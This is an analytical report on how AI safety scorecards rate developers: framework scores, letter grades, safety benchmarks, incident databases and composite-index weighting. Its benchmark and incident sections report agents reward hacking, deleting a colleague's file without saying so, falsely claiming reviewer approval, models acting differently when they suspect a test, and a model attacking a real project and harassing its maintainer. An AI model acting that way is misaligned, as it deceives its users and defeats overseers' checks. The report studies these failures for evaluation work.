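An earlier set of SaferAI's scores, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) attached to its July 2025 index, shows how the weighting works. Anthropic received 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out. These criteria had equal weight, so Anthropic got 30% for its handling of known risks. That part made up 40% of the risk identification dimension, which in turn made up a quarter of the total:

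30% × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3 percentage points of the overall score

A perfect explanation of the exclusions would have added another 4.5 points. In the later paper, only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
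| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

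Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. They have no score and don't appear in the ranking, so Cohere is last with 8%.

The weakest areas are easier to interpret than the totals. No company scored above 10% on a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

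A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, as the last row shows. Stelling and colleagues use this figure to argue that companies could triple the median score without inventing anything. The argument is strongest for governance, where the best provisions add up to 75%, the median company scores 20%, and steps such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor require no scientific breakthrough.

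The exact figure is less certain, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks out scores where the researchers happened to be generous, which inflates the total. Provisions written for different companies may also not work well together. Even so, some companies have already made much firmer commitments than their competitors, which weakens the claim that such commitments are impractical.

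The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026 but does not describe the changes. The scores in the table predate that update and cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch covers more than companies' frameworks, including the safety research they publish. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, as Stelling and colleagues note, whereas SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than DeepMind. DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which SaferAI's criteria don't count. Stein-Perlman last updated the tracker on September 15, 2025, so it is now more useful as a record of that period than as a guide to current practice. The Future of Life Institute still uses the tracker's list of safety research as evidence for Existential Safety, and has added newer papers and companies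 that the tracker didn't cover.

### Why a B- and 34% can describe the same company

The institute's reviewers worked with SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence, but gave their own grades. Five companies have results from both teams.

| Company | Institute's grade for frameworks | SaferAI's overall score | Did both teams judge the same version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | No |
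| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | Yes, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | No |
| Meta | C- | 21% | No |
| xAI | D | 16% | Yes, August 2025 |

The two teams rank the companies in the same order except for Google DeepMind and Meta, which are less than one percentage point apart in SaferAI's unrounded results. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because the institute's index covers more than frameworks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also puts DeepMind ahead in the domain that covers only frameworks.

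SaferAI's 34% and the institute's B- seem to conflict mostly because their scales differ. SaferAI's 100% represents the highest standard its authors could describe, with aviation and nuclear power as models, and they call the benchmark aspirational. A 34% on that scale is therefore not equivalent to 34% on an American exam, which would be a failing grade. The institute's letters run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a B- is worth 2.7.

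Both teams judged the same documents for OpenAI and xAI, so those companies' results allow a rough conversion from percentages to letter grades. OpenAI's 33% corresponds to a C+ (2.3), and xAI's 16% to a D (1.0). On a straight line through those points, Anthropic's 34% becomes about 2.4, also a C+. Newer documents and differences of judgement would then account for the remaining step up to its actual grade of B-. The same line predicts a D+ for both DeepMind and Meta, but DeepMind's actual grade is two steps higher and Meta's is one step higher.

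A conversion based on two companies is weakly supported, and it can't distinguish a lenient scale from lenient reviewers, since either would raise every company's grade. Still, the three companies with newer documents all did better than the conversion predicts, which suggests that the documents' dates made some difference.

It isn't obvious that the date should have helped Anthropic. Under older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The institute's reviewers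 condemned the weaker pause commitment but credited the company with detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports.

The institute also gave its reviewers a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI had left out as less comprehensive. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and defines a large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A reviewer who read both documents would find fewer gaps than one who read only the main policy.

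Grades also depend on who is judging. The institute's reviewers evidently considered more than the text of companies' frameworks. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each, partly because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework, so SaferAI would have nothing to score. xAI, which does have a framework, received a D, only one step higher.

SaferAI's scores for the same policy also change over time. OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025, but its score for risk identification rose from 27% in the July 2025 ratings to 32% in the later paper. Its score for risk analysis fell from 34%, in the ratings attached by the Future of Life Institute (2025), to 28%. The criteria, or how the researchers applied them, must have changed. A five-point difference between companies in one dimension is therefore weak evidence of which has the better policy.

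The two results also describe different parts of the expectation gap. SaferAI compares what companies have committed to with what it thinks responsible companies should commit to. The missing 66% in Anthropic's score therefore reflects SaferAI's view that the company's commitments are inadequate, and doesn't show that Anthropic has broken any of them. The institute's overall grade combines commitments with evidence of performance, such as tests a company has run, so a reader can't tell from a C which of the two is lacking.

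### Kept promises, guarded weights and silence

Both teams acknowledge that they can't verify everything they grade. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may underrate companies with good private practices and overrate those that make detailed promises and ignore them. They say outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits.

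Outsiders can see some broken promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI scores only frameworks, so this did not affect xAI's rating. The institute's reviewers could take such conduct into account, and they found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match company policy. They relied on lawsuits, complaints and journalists for that finding, but rushed tests may leave no public trace.

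A company that scores well may still manage risk poorly, even if it keeps its promises, because SaferAI checks whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn points for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by someone without the skill or independence to do it properly.

The clearest gap in these assessments is the protection of model weights. The institute says it cannot assess companies' spending on this security because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI scores what companies' frameworks say about security measures, and the results range from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on the subject and names its encryption standards, while xAI's says little more than that its security is appropriate. Amazon's detail is useful because an auditor or an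 employee could check it, but the scores can't show which company's weights would be harder to steal.

The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice when a company discloses little. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

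A questionnaire can distinguish some cases that look the same in public documents. The form the Future of Life Institute (2025) used for its previous edition let a company say that it had a public whistleblowing policy, a private one or none, or that it preferred not to answer. The last three would look the same in a search of public documents, and they remain indistinguishable if the company doesn't return the form.

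SaferAI partly addresses the problem by grading companies on practices it thinks they ought to document publicly. A low score is then a fair criticism of the document even if the company does more in private. This approach works well for a promise to pause or a named risk officer, because the public can't hold a company to a commitment it has never seen. It works less well for security, where secrecy can be legitimate.

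Companies in China are harder to grade from public documents because they report to the authorities and have less reason to publish voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of published policies for negligence. But China's binding rules don't explicitly address frontier risks, so reviewers had no basis for assuming that tests missing from the public documents were in government files.

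Marking such cases "unknown" would make the ranking less definite. If DeepSeek's governance grade could be anything from an F to an A+, its overall grade could range from an F to a D with every other grade unchanged. At the top of that range, it would overtake Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

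## Measuring model behaviour and real incidents

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour without relying on what its developer discloses, so they can learn something even about DeepSeek and Mistral. These tests produce percentages that look precise, but their meaning depends on how the testers arrived at them.

### From prompts to a score

A safety benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a model does. One of the best known, HarmBench, consists of requests that a model ought to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five benchmarks. Each model answers 400 prompts, and two other AI models grade every answer on a five-point scale. The Stanford researchers average the grades into a HarmBench score, then average that with the other four benchmark scores into an overall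 safety score.

Most benchmarks use a cruder measure, the pass rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the boundaries. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model can lose as many points for a crude insult as for usable instructions for a weapon.

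The benchmarks also cover risks unevenly. In 170 of the 210, the testers picked known risks and fixed the triggers in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two search for unforeseen ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Some developers and outside evaluators run their own tests of such abilities, but a grader who relies on public benchmarks will learn almost nothing about loss of control.

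Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that contain such a request. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each request is.

| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
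|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues print different results for the bottom two rows, apparently by mistake. The model fails about seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm in the benchmark, but about 800 times as often per million real queries. Neither comparison measures harm, because one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

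### One score, several behaviours

Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether HELM Safety's results reflect a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its five benchmarks seemed to measure that trait, but on three of them the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so the models differed too little to analyse. This is a common problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models' scores were bunched together on 29.

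HarmBench, with a 67% pass rate, could still distinguish between the models. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models' results on 398 of its items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set inside a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. If a single trait explained the results, one number per model, combined with each item's difficulty, should be enough to predict which items the model passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their best method with one number per model gave the actual result a probability of about 72% on average, while a method that gave each model a separate number for each type of item gave it about 77%. (These are geometric means, converted from the paper's log-losses of 0.322 and 0.258.) Separate numbers still predicted better without the copyright items, but by a smaller margin.

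Copyright probably stood out because reciting a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. A developer could therefore rank higher on HarmBench because its models memorised fewer song lyrics.

The researchers also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on the single score, the two companies' models still performed differently on 13 items. When they matched models separately on each type of item, only one such difference remained. Combining the three types into one score may have created most of the apparent differences between the companies, but the separate scores use the same items, so matching on them could also hide real differences.

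### The same questions in another format

A model's score can change even when the questions stay the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work on a task.

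Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into pieces for several copies of the model and then combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, but some individual scores changed much more, in both directions. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

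Map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so Gringras ran a further experiment on format alone. Without the options, scores rose by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open ones, so the increases may come from differences in marking as much as from the models' behaviour. Either way, they make it harder to compare two developers' published results, because the developers may have used different formats.

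Gringras also estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks would distinguish the models' safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. An interval that wide can't show that the composite is worthless, but nobody should base a release decision on it. (Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.)

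### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Benchmarks for AI agents test what a model does when it can use tools and change files. One common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models do this. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

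| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is spread across them. Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the others, or that it cheats 8% of the time in all of them. A developer could fix the first problem by finding two specific flaws, but the second would suggest a general tendency to cheat. Flash's 62.8% is less ambiguous, because Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to average that much.

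TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends keeping the cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities like those in the test would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The counts also depend on whether evaluators notice the cheating. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case. It warns that the software may have missed some cases, so its figures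 don't establish any model's true rate of cheating. Many researchers give readers little help in judging such errors. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance.

Google's models differ so much that a company-level cheating rate is hard to define. The plain average of Neon and Flash is 35.4%, which is far from either model's rate. An average weighted by use would come closer to what customers experience, but Google would have to disclose how much each model is used. If Neon accounted for 90% of use, the average would be 13.5%, and if Flash did, it would be 57.3%. With a weighted average, Google could also improve its score by moving customers to Neon, without making either model safer.

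A regulator concerned about what Google is willing to sell learns more from the rate for Google's worst model than from any average. But that rate doesn't show that Google neglects agent safety in general, because according to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection better than any other models in the tracker.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it believes it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

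A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the effect on its scores can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes for real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its ordinary work, users will experience a rate of 4.5%, more than 20 times as high. The two rates would be the same if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, so testers also need to know how often it does so in real use.

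A model that recognises a test could also distort measurements of its dangerous skills by deliberately performing below its ability. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on both problems in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A falling rate of misbehaviour or a falling score for dangerous skills would normally reassure a regulator, but both become weaker evidence of safety as models get better at spotting tests.

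### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own report that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

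The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when the testers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. A benchmark of questions about right and wrong would have missed this. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they improved.

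This episode is hard to score in a company's safety record. Anthropic trained the model, but the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, a setup ordinary customers would not have encountered. The episode is strong evidence of what Mythos 5 may do without safeguards, but weak evidence of how often customers' agents attack anyone. A scorecard that simply counted it against Anthropic would also reward developers who keep government testers out.

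The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that on three occasions a Claude model began attacking outside systems during an evaluation. It also reports that Anthropic plans to have METR independently review its incidents.

### What incident records leave out

Incident databases differ greatly in size because their compilers look for different things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Nobody has verified these reports. An AI model classified them, rating 1,468 as involving no real damage and 121 as involving severe harm.

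Neither database can show how many incidents happen. Programmers are much more likely than most users to notice an agent's mistakes and post about them. An agent may also hide what it did. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of its 44 cases, and a list like this leaves out any case in which the deception succeeded.

Mandatory reports should eventually help, but the laws define incidents narrowly and keep many of the reports confidential. Companies also can't report incidents they never discover. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so it may look worse.

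Lawsuits can reveal evidence that no database contains, such as private conversations with a chatbot. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes a suit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, claim that ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal thoughts. Claims like this are unproven when a suit is filed, and a settlement may leave them undecided. The number of suits also depends on whether families learn about the conversations and can find a lawyer.

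Even with complete records, an assessor would have to work out what difference the model made. Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide, so a count of deaths among ChatGPT users can't show how many the chatbot contributed to. The assessor would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or examine individual conversations. Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty when the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

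### The missing denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Suppose one developer, Alder, has 40 known incidents in 200 million agent sessions, and another, Birch, has 10 in 10 million. Alder has four times as many known incidents, but Birch's rate is five times as high, at 1 per million sessions compared with Alder's 0.2.

Under-reporting could change the answer again. If Alder discovers only a tenth of its incidents and Birch discovers all of its own, Alder actually had 400, or 2 per million sessions, and is the more dangerous of the two. The ranking reverses if the share of incidents Birch discovers is more than five times Alder's. The choice of unit can also change the ranking. If Birch's sessions last ten times as long on average, its reported rate per hour of work is half of Alder's.

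Some researchers avoid the problem by starting with a known number of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded checks on its work, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because ordinary work doesn't always offer an opportunity to cheat. They also apply only to the kinds of users and tasks in the sample, but developers could publish the same statistics for their own products.

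### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose a model completes n trials without a single failure. If its true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the chance of failure could still be as high as 1%. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. A failure rate of one in a million could still produce a thousand failures in a billion uses.

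The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, resemble real use and reveal every failure. Repeated runs of one scenario can be far from independent. For an agent that went through 25 scenarios five times each without cheating, the bound would be 2.4% if all 125 runs were independent. If all five runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, they would provide no more evidence than one run, and the bound would be 11%. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass any number of trials and still fail in real use.

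The risk of catastrophe is even harder to measure, because nobody can run catastrophes as trials. No AI catastrophe has occurred in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release. If each year counts as one independent trial, that record is compatible with an annual chance of catastrophe as high as 53%. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.) The record therefore provides almost no evidence that the risk is as low as people expect of aviation.

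Testers can learn more by measuring the steps that would lead to a disaster. Suppose an agent tries to escape its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000, and monitors miss fewer than one attempt in 1,000. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support each figure, and multiplying them gives less than one undetected attempt per million runs. But the multiplication is valid only if escape attempts and monitoring failures are independent. If an agent tries to escape mainly when it has found a way around the monitors, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

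Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would force someone to write down what a particular disaster might destroy and who would pay for it. Insurers would still need to estimate how likely the disaster is, without the long record of past claims that they use for fires and car crashes.

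## Combining many indicators into one grade

A single grade for each company has to combine refusal rates, framework scores and incident records, which come in different units. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers indexes that rank countries on subjects like innovation, but the steps are the same for companies. The builder puts the indicators on a common scale, decides how to handle missing data, sets weights, combines the results, and tests how much the ranking depends on those choices.

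The OECD wants index builders to first define what they are measuring. It complains that indexes too often mix inputs with outputs, for example by counting both research spending and new products. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does this by counting both published safety research, an input, and a record of serious incidents, an output, toward the overall grade. The mixture makes sense if the grade describes how responsibly a company behaves in general, but readers would be mistaken to treat it as an estimate of how much harm the company's models will do.

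### Putting indicators on a common scale

Gray Swan's cheating rates for six models range from 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), so a combined grade that includes them depends heavily on the choice of scale.

The simplest method is to rank the models from one to six. Extreme values can't distort a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. Neon is one place behind Fable 5.2 and Grok is one place behind Hydrogen, although the first gap is 4 percentage points and the second is 32.

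Min-max scaling keeps the distances. It gives the best model 1, the worst 0, and the others a score in proportion:

score = (highest rate − model's rate) ÷ (highest rate − lowest rate)

Grok 4.7 has a rate of 50.9%, so it scores (62.8 − 50.9) ÷ (62.8 − 0.8) = 0.19. If Google withdrew Flash, Grok would become the worst model and its score would fall to 0, even though Grok hadn't changed. Standardised scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is from the average, also depend on which other models are in the group.

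A grader could instead compare every model with a fixed target, such as a cheating rate of 1%, so that a model's score would change only when its own cheating rate did. This suits safety better than the relative methods, because the public wants to know whether a company is good enough, not just whether it beats its competitors. The drawback is that somebody has to justify the target.

Graders can also sort results into categories. If they base the categories on percentiles, they may turn trivial differences into large ones. This could easily happen with the safety benchmarks on which the average model already passes 92% to 94% of items. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by defining its letter grades in absolute terms, but the steps between its grades are uneven. A company gains 0.7 points by rising from an F to a D- but only 0.3 by rising from a D- to a D.

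### Why 2.55 became 2.66

Anthropic's letter grades in the six domains convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is 2.66. The other eight companies' scores also exceed the averages of their letter grades, by 0.06 to 0.31.

The likely explanation is that the Future of Life Institute rounds down when it converts a domain average into a letter, but uses the unrounded averages for the overall score. An average of 2.6 would appear as a C+, because a B- requires at least 2.7. On this assumption, Anthropic's overall score could be anything from 2.55 to just under 2.90, and all nine published scores fall within the ranges calculated this way. Rounding to the nearest letter doesn't fit, because Meta's score could then be no higher than about 1.26, and its published score is 1.32.

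The overall letter grades in the institute's table follow the same rule. Rounding to the nearest letter instead would change six of the nine grades. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. The widely reported finding that no company got above a C+ therefore depends on the rounding rule.

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.30. The C+ in the institute's text may be left over from the previous edition, in which OpenAI had that grade. If only two reviewers graded one of the domains, one of them could have raised OpenAI to a C+ by increasing a single grade by one step.

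Rounding to letters also hides why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.88 against 0.87. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grades in five domains and a better one in the sixth, governance, so Z.ai's lead must come entirely from the decimals that the letters leave out.

### Filling in missing evidence

How a grader should treat missing data depends on why it is missing. A questionnaire answer may be missing by accident, such as when an email goes astray, or for a reason the grader can observe, such as a Chinese company's habit of reporting to the authorities instead of the public. Or a company may say nothing about its tests because the tests were poor, so the data is missing because of what it would show. Most methods for filling gaps don't work in this last case, and the OECD points out that no statistical test can detect it.

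One option is to drop every company with incomplete data. For the institute's questionnaire, that would remove four of the nine companies, probably including some of those that most need scrutiny. Another is to fill each gap with the average of the companies that answered, but then a company with below-average practices could raise its grade by not answering.

Scoring a missing answer as zero gives companies a reason to disclose, but it also penalises legitimate secrecy, as in Wang and colleagues' scores for weight security. Statisticians often prefer multiple imputation, in which they fill in each missing answer several times with different plausible values and report how much the result varies. To choose those values, they need a model of how the missing answers relate to the known ones, and data from nine companies is too little to build a good one.

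When a grader has no information about a domain, calculating the full range of possible overall grades is simpler than choosing a value to fill in. If a company averages 2.0 in five domains and the sixth is unknown, counting the sixth as zero gives 1.67, a D+. Filling it with the company's own average gives 2.00, a C. Allowing any grade from F to A+ in the sixth domain gives a range of 1.67 to 2.38, or D+ to C+. A reader who sees only the D+ can't tell how much of it is due to missing information.

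### Setting the weights

The usual way to combine scores is the weighted arithmetic mean. If x₁ to x₆ are the domain scores and w₁ to w₆ are weights that add up to 1, the overall score is

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The Future of Life Institute gives each of its six domains equal weight. The OECD says that all weights are value judgements, including equal ones, which may just hide the lack of a reason for choosing others.

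Equal domain weights also produce proportions that few people would choose on purpose when domains contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer treated all the indicators in a domain equally, the three whistleblowing indicators would make up three quarters of the governance domain and 12.5% of the overall grade. External safety testing before release, one of six indicators in Risk Assessment, would make up 2.8% of the overall grade.

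Double counting can also give one practice more weight than intended. A company that signed the Seoul commitments gets credit under Information Sharing. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a safety framework also got a small increase under Safety Frameworks for signing such commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the gesture as "generic".

People who build composite grades often look for double counting by checking which scores rise and fall together. Across the nine companies, the letter grades for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.60 for Risk Assessment and Current Harms. But a high correlation doesn't prove that two domains measure the same thing. The OECD gives the example of firms' internet use and website ownership, which correlated at 0.88 but may still be separate aspects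 of how businesses adopt technology. Likewise, writing a good policy and testing a model well are different activities, even if the same companies tend to do both.

There are several alternatives to equal weights:

- Principal components analysis derives weights from the correlations. It gives little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the others, however important that indicator is, and it is unreliable with nine companies and 37 indicators.
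- The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each company the weights that suit it best. Z.ai's would all go to Current Harms. The method is useful for answering a company that blames its grade on the weights, but it doesn't help anyone decide what matters.
- Budget allocation asks experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD considers it suitable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, so it could work for the six domains.
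- Opinion polls can supply the public's priorities. They are cheap, and they fit an index that is supposed to measure companies against public expectations, but respondents may know little about what each domain covers.

Budget allocation is probably the best of these for AI scorecards, because the experts would have to state and defend their priorities. Running it once with experts and once with a citizens' panel, and showing both results, would be even better.

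The weights barely affect the top of the institute's ranking. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. The unrounded averages put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on Risk Assessment, but by less than 0.4. If the other domains were weighted equally, Risk Assessment would need more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to come first.

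The grades are less stable than the ranking. Without Existential Safety, the average of Anthropic's letters rises from 2.55 to 2.80, a B-. (People disagree about whether existential risk belongs in such a grade at all.)

The order can also change lower in the ranking. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall, but xAI has the better grade in both Risk Assessment (D- against F) and Safety Frameworks (D against D-). The two companies have the same grades in three other domains, so Z.ai's lead comes from Current Harms, where it has a C and xAI has an F. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, xAI would rank above Z.ai 40% of the time. Someone who cares mainly about whether a company has tested for dangerous capabilities and written down its limits has good reason to put xAI first.

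### When a strength may offset a weakness

With an arithmetic mean, a gain in one domain always cancels an equal loss in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information makes up for much of its D+ for existential safety. The weighted geometric mean makes this harder, because it multiplies the scores:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₆^w₆

With equal weights, the geometric mean of Anthropic's grades is 2.45. Raising its existential safety grade by one step, from D+ to C-, would add 0.11, while raising its information sharing grade by one step, from B+ to A-, would add only 0.05. Under the arithmetic mean, each change would add 0.07. A company that wants a better overall grade therefore has more reason to improve its weakest area under the geometric mean.

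The drawback is that a single F makes the whole product zero. Six of the nine companies therefore tie for last place, and Meta, with five passing domain grades, scores the same as Mistral.

| Company | Published score | Mean of the letters | Without Existential Safety | Domains weighted by number of indicators | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.68 | 2.45 |
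| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.10 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0 |
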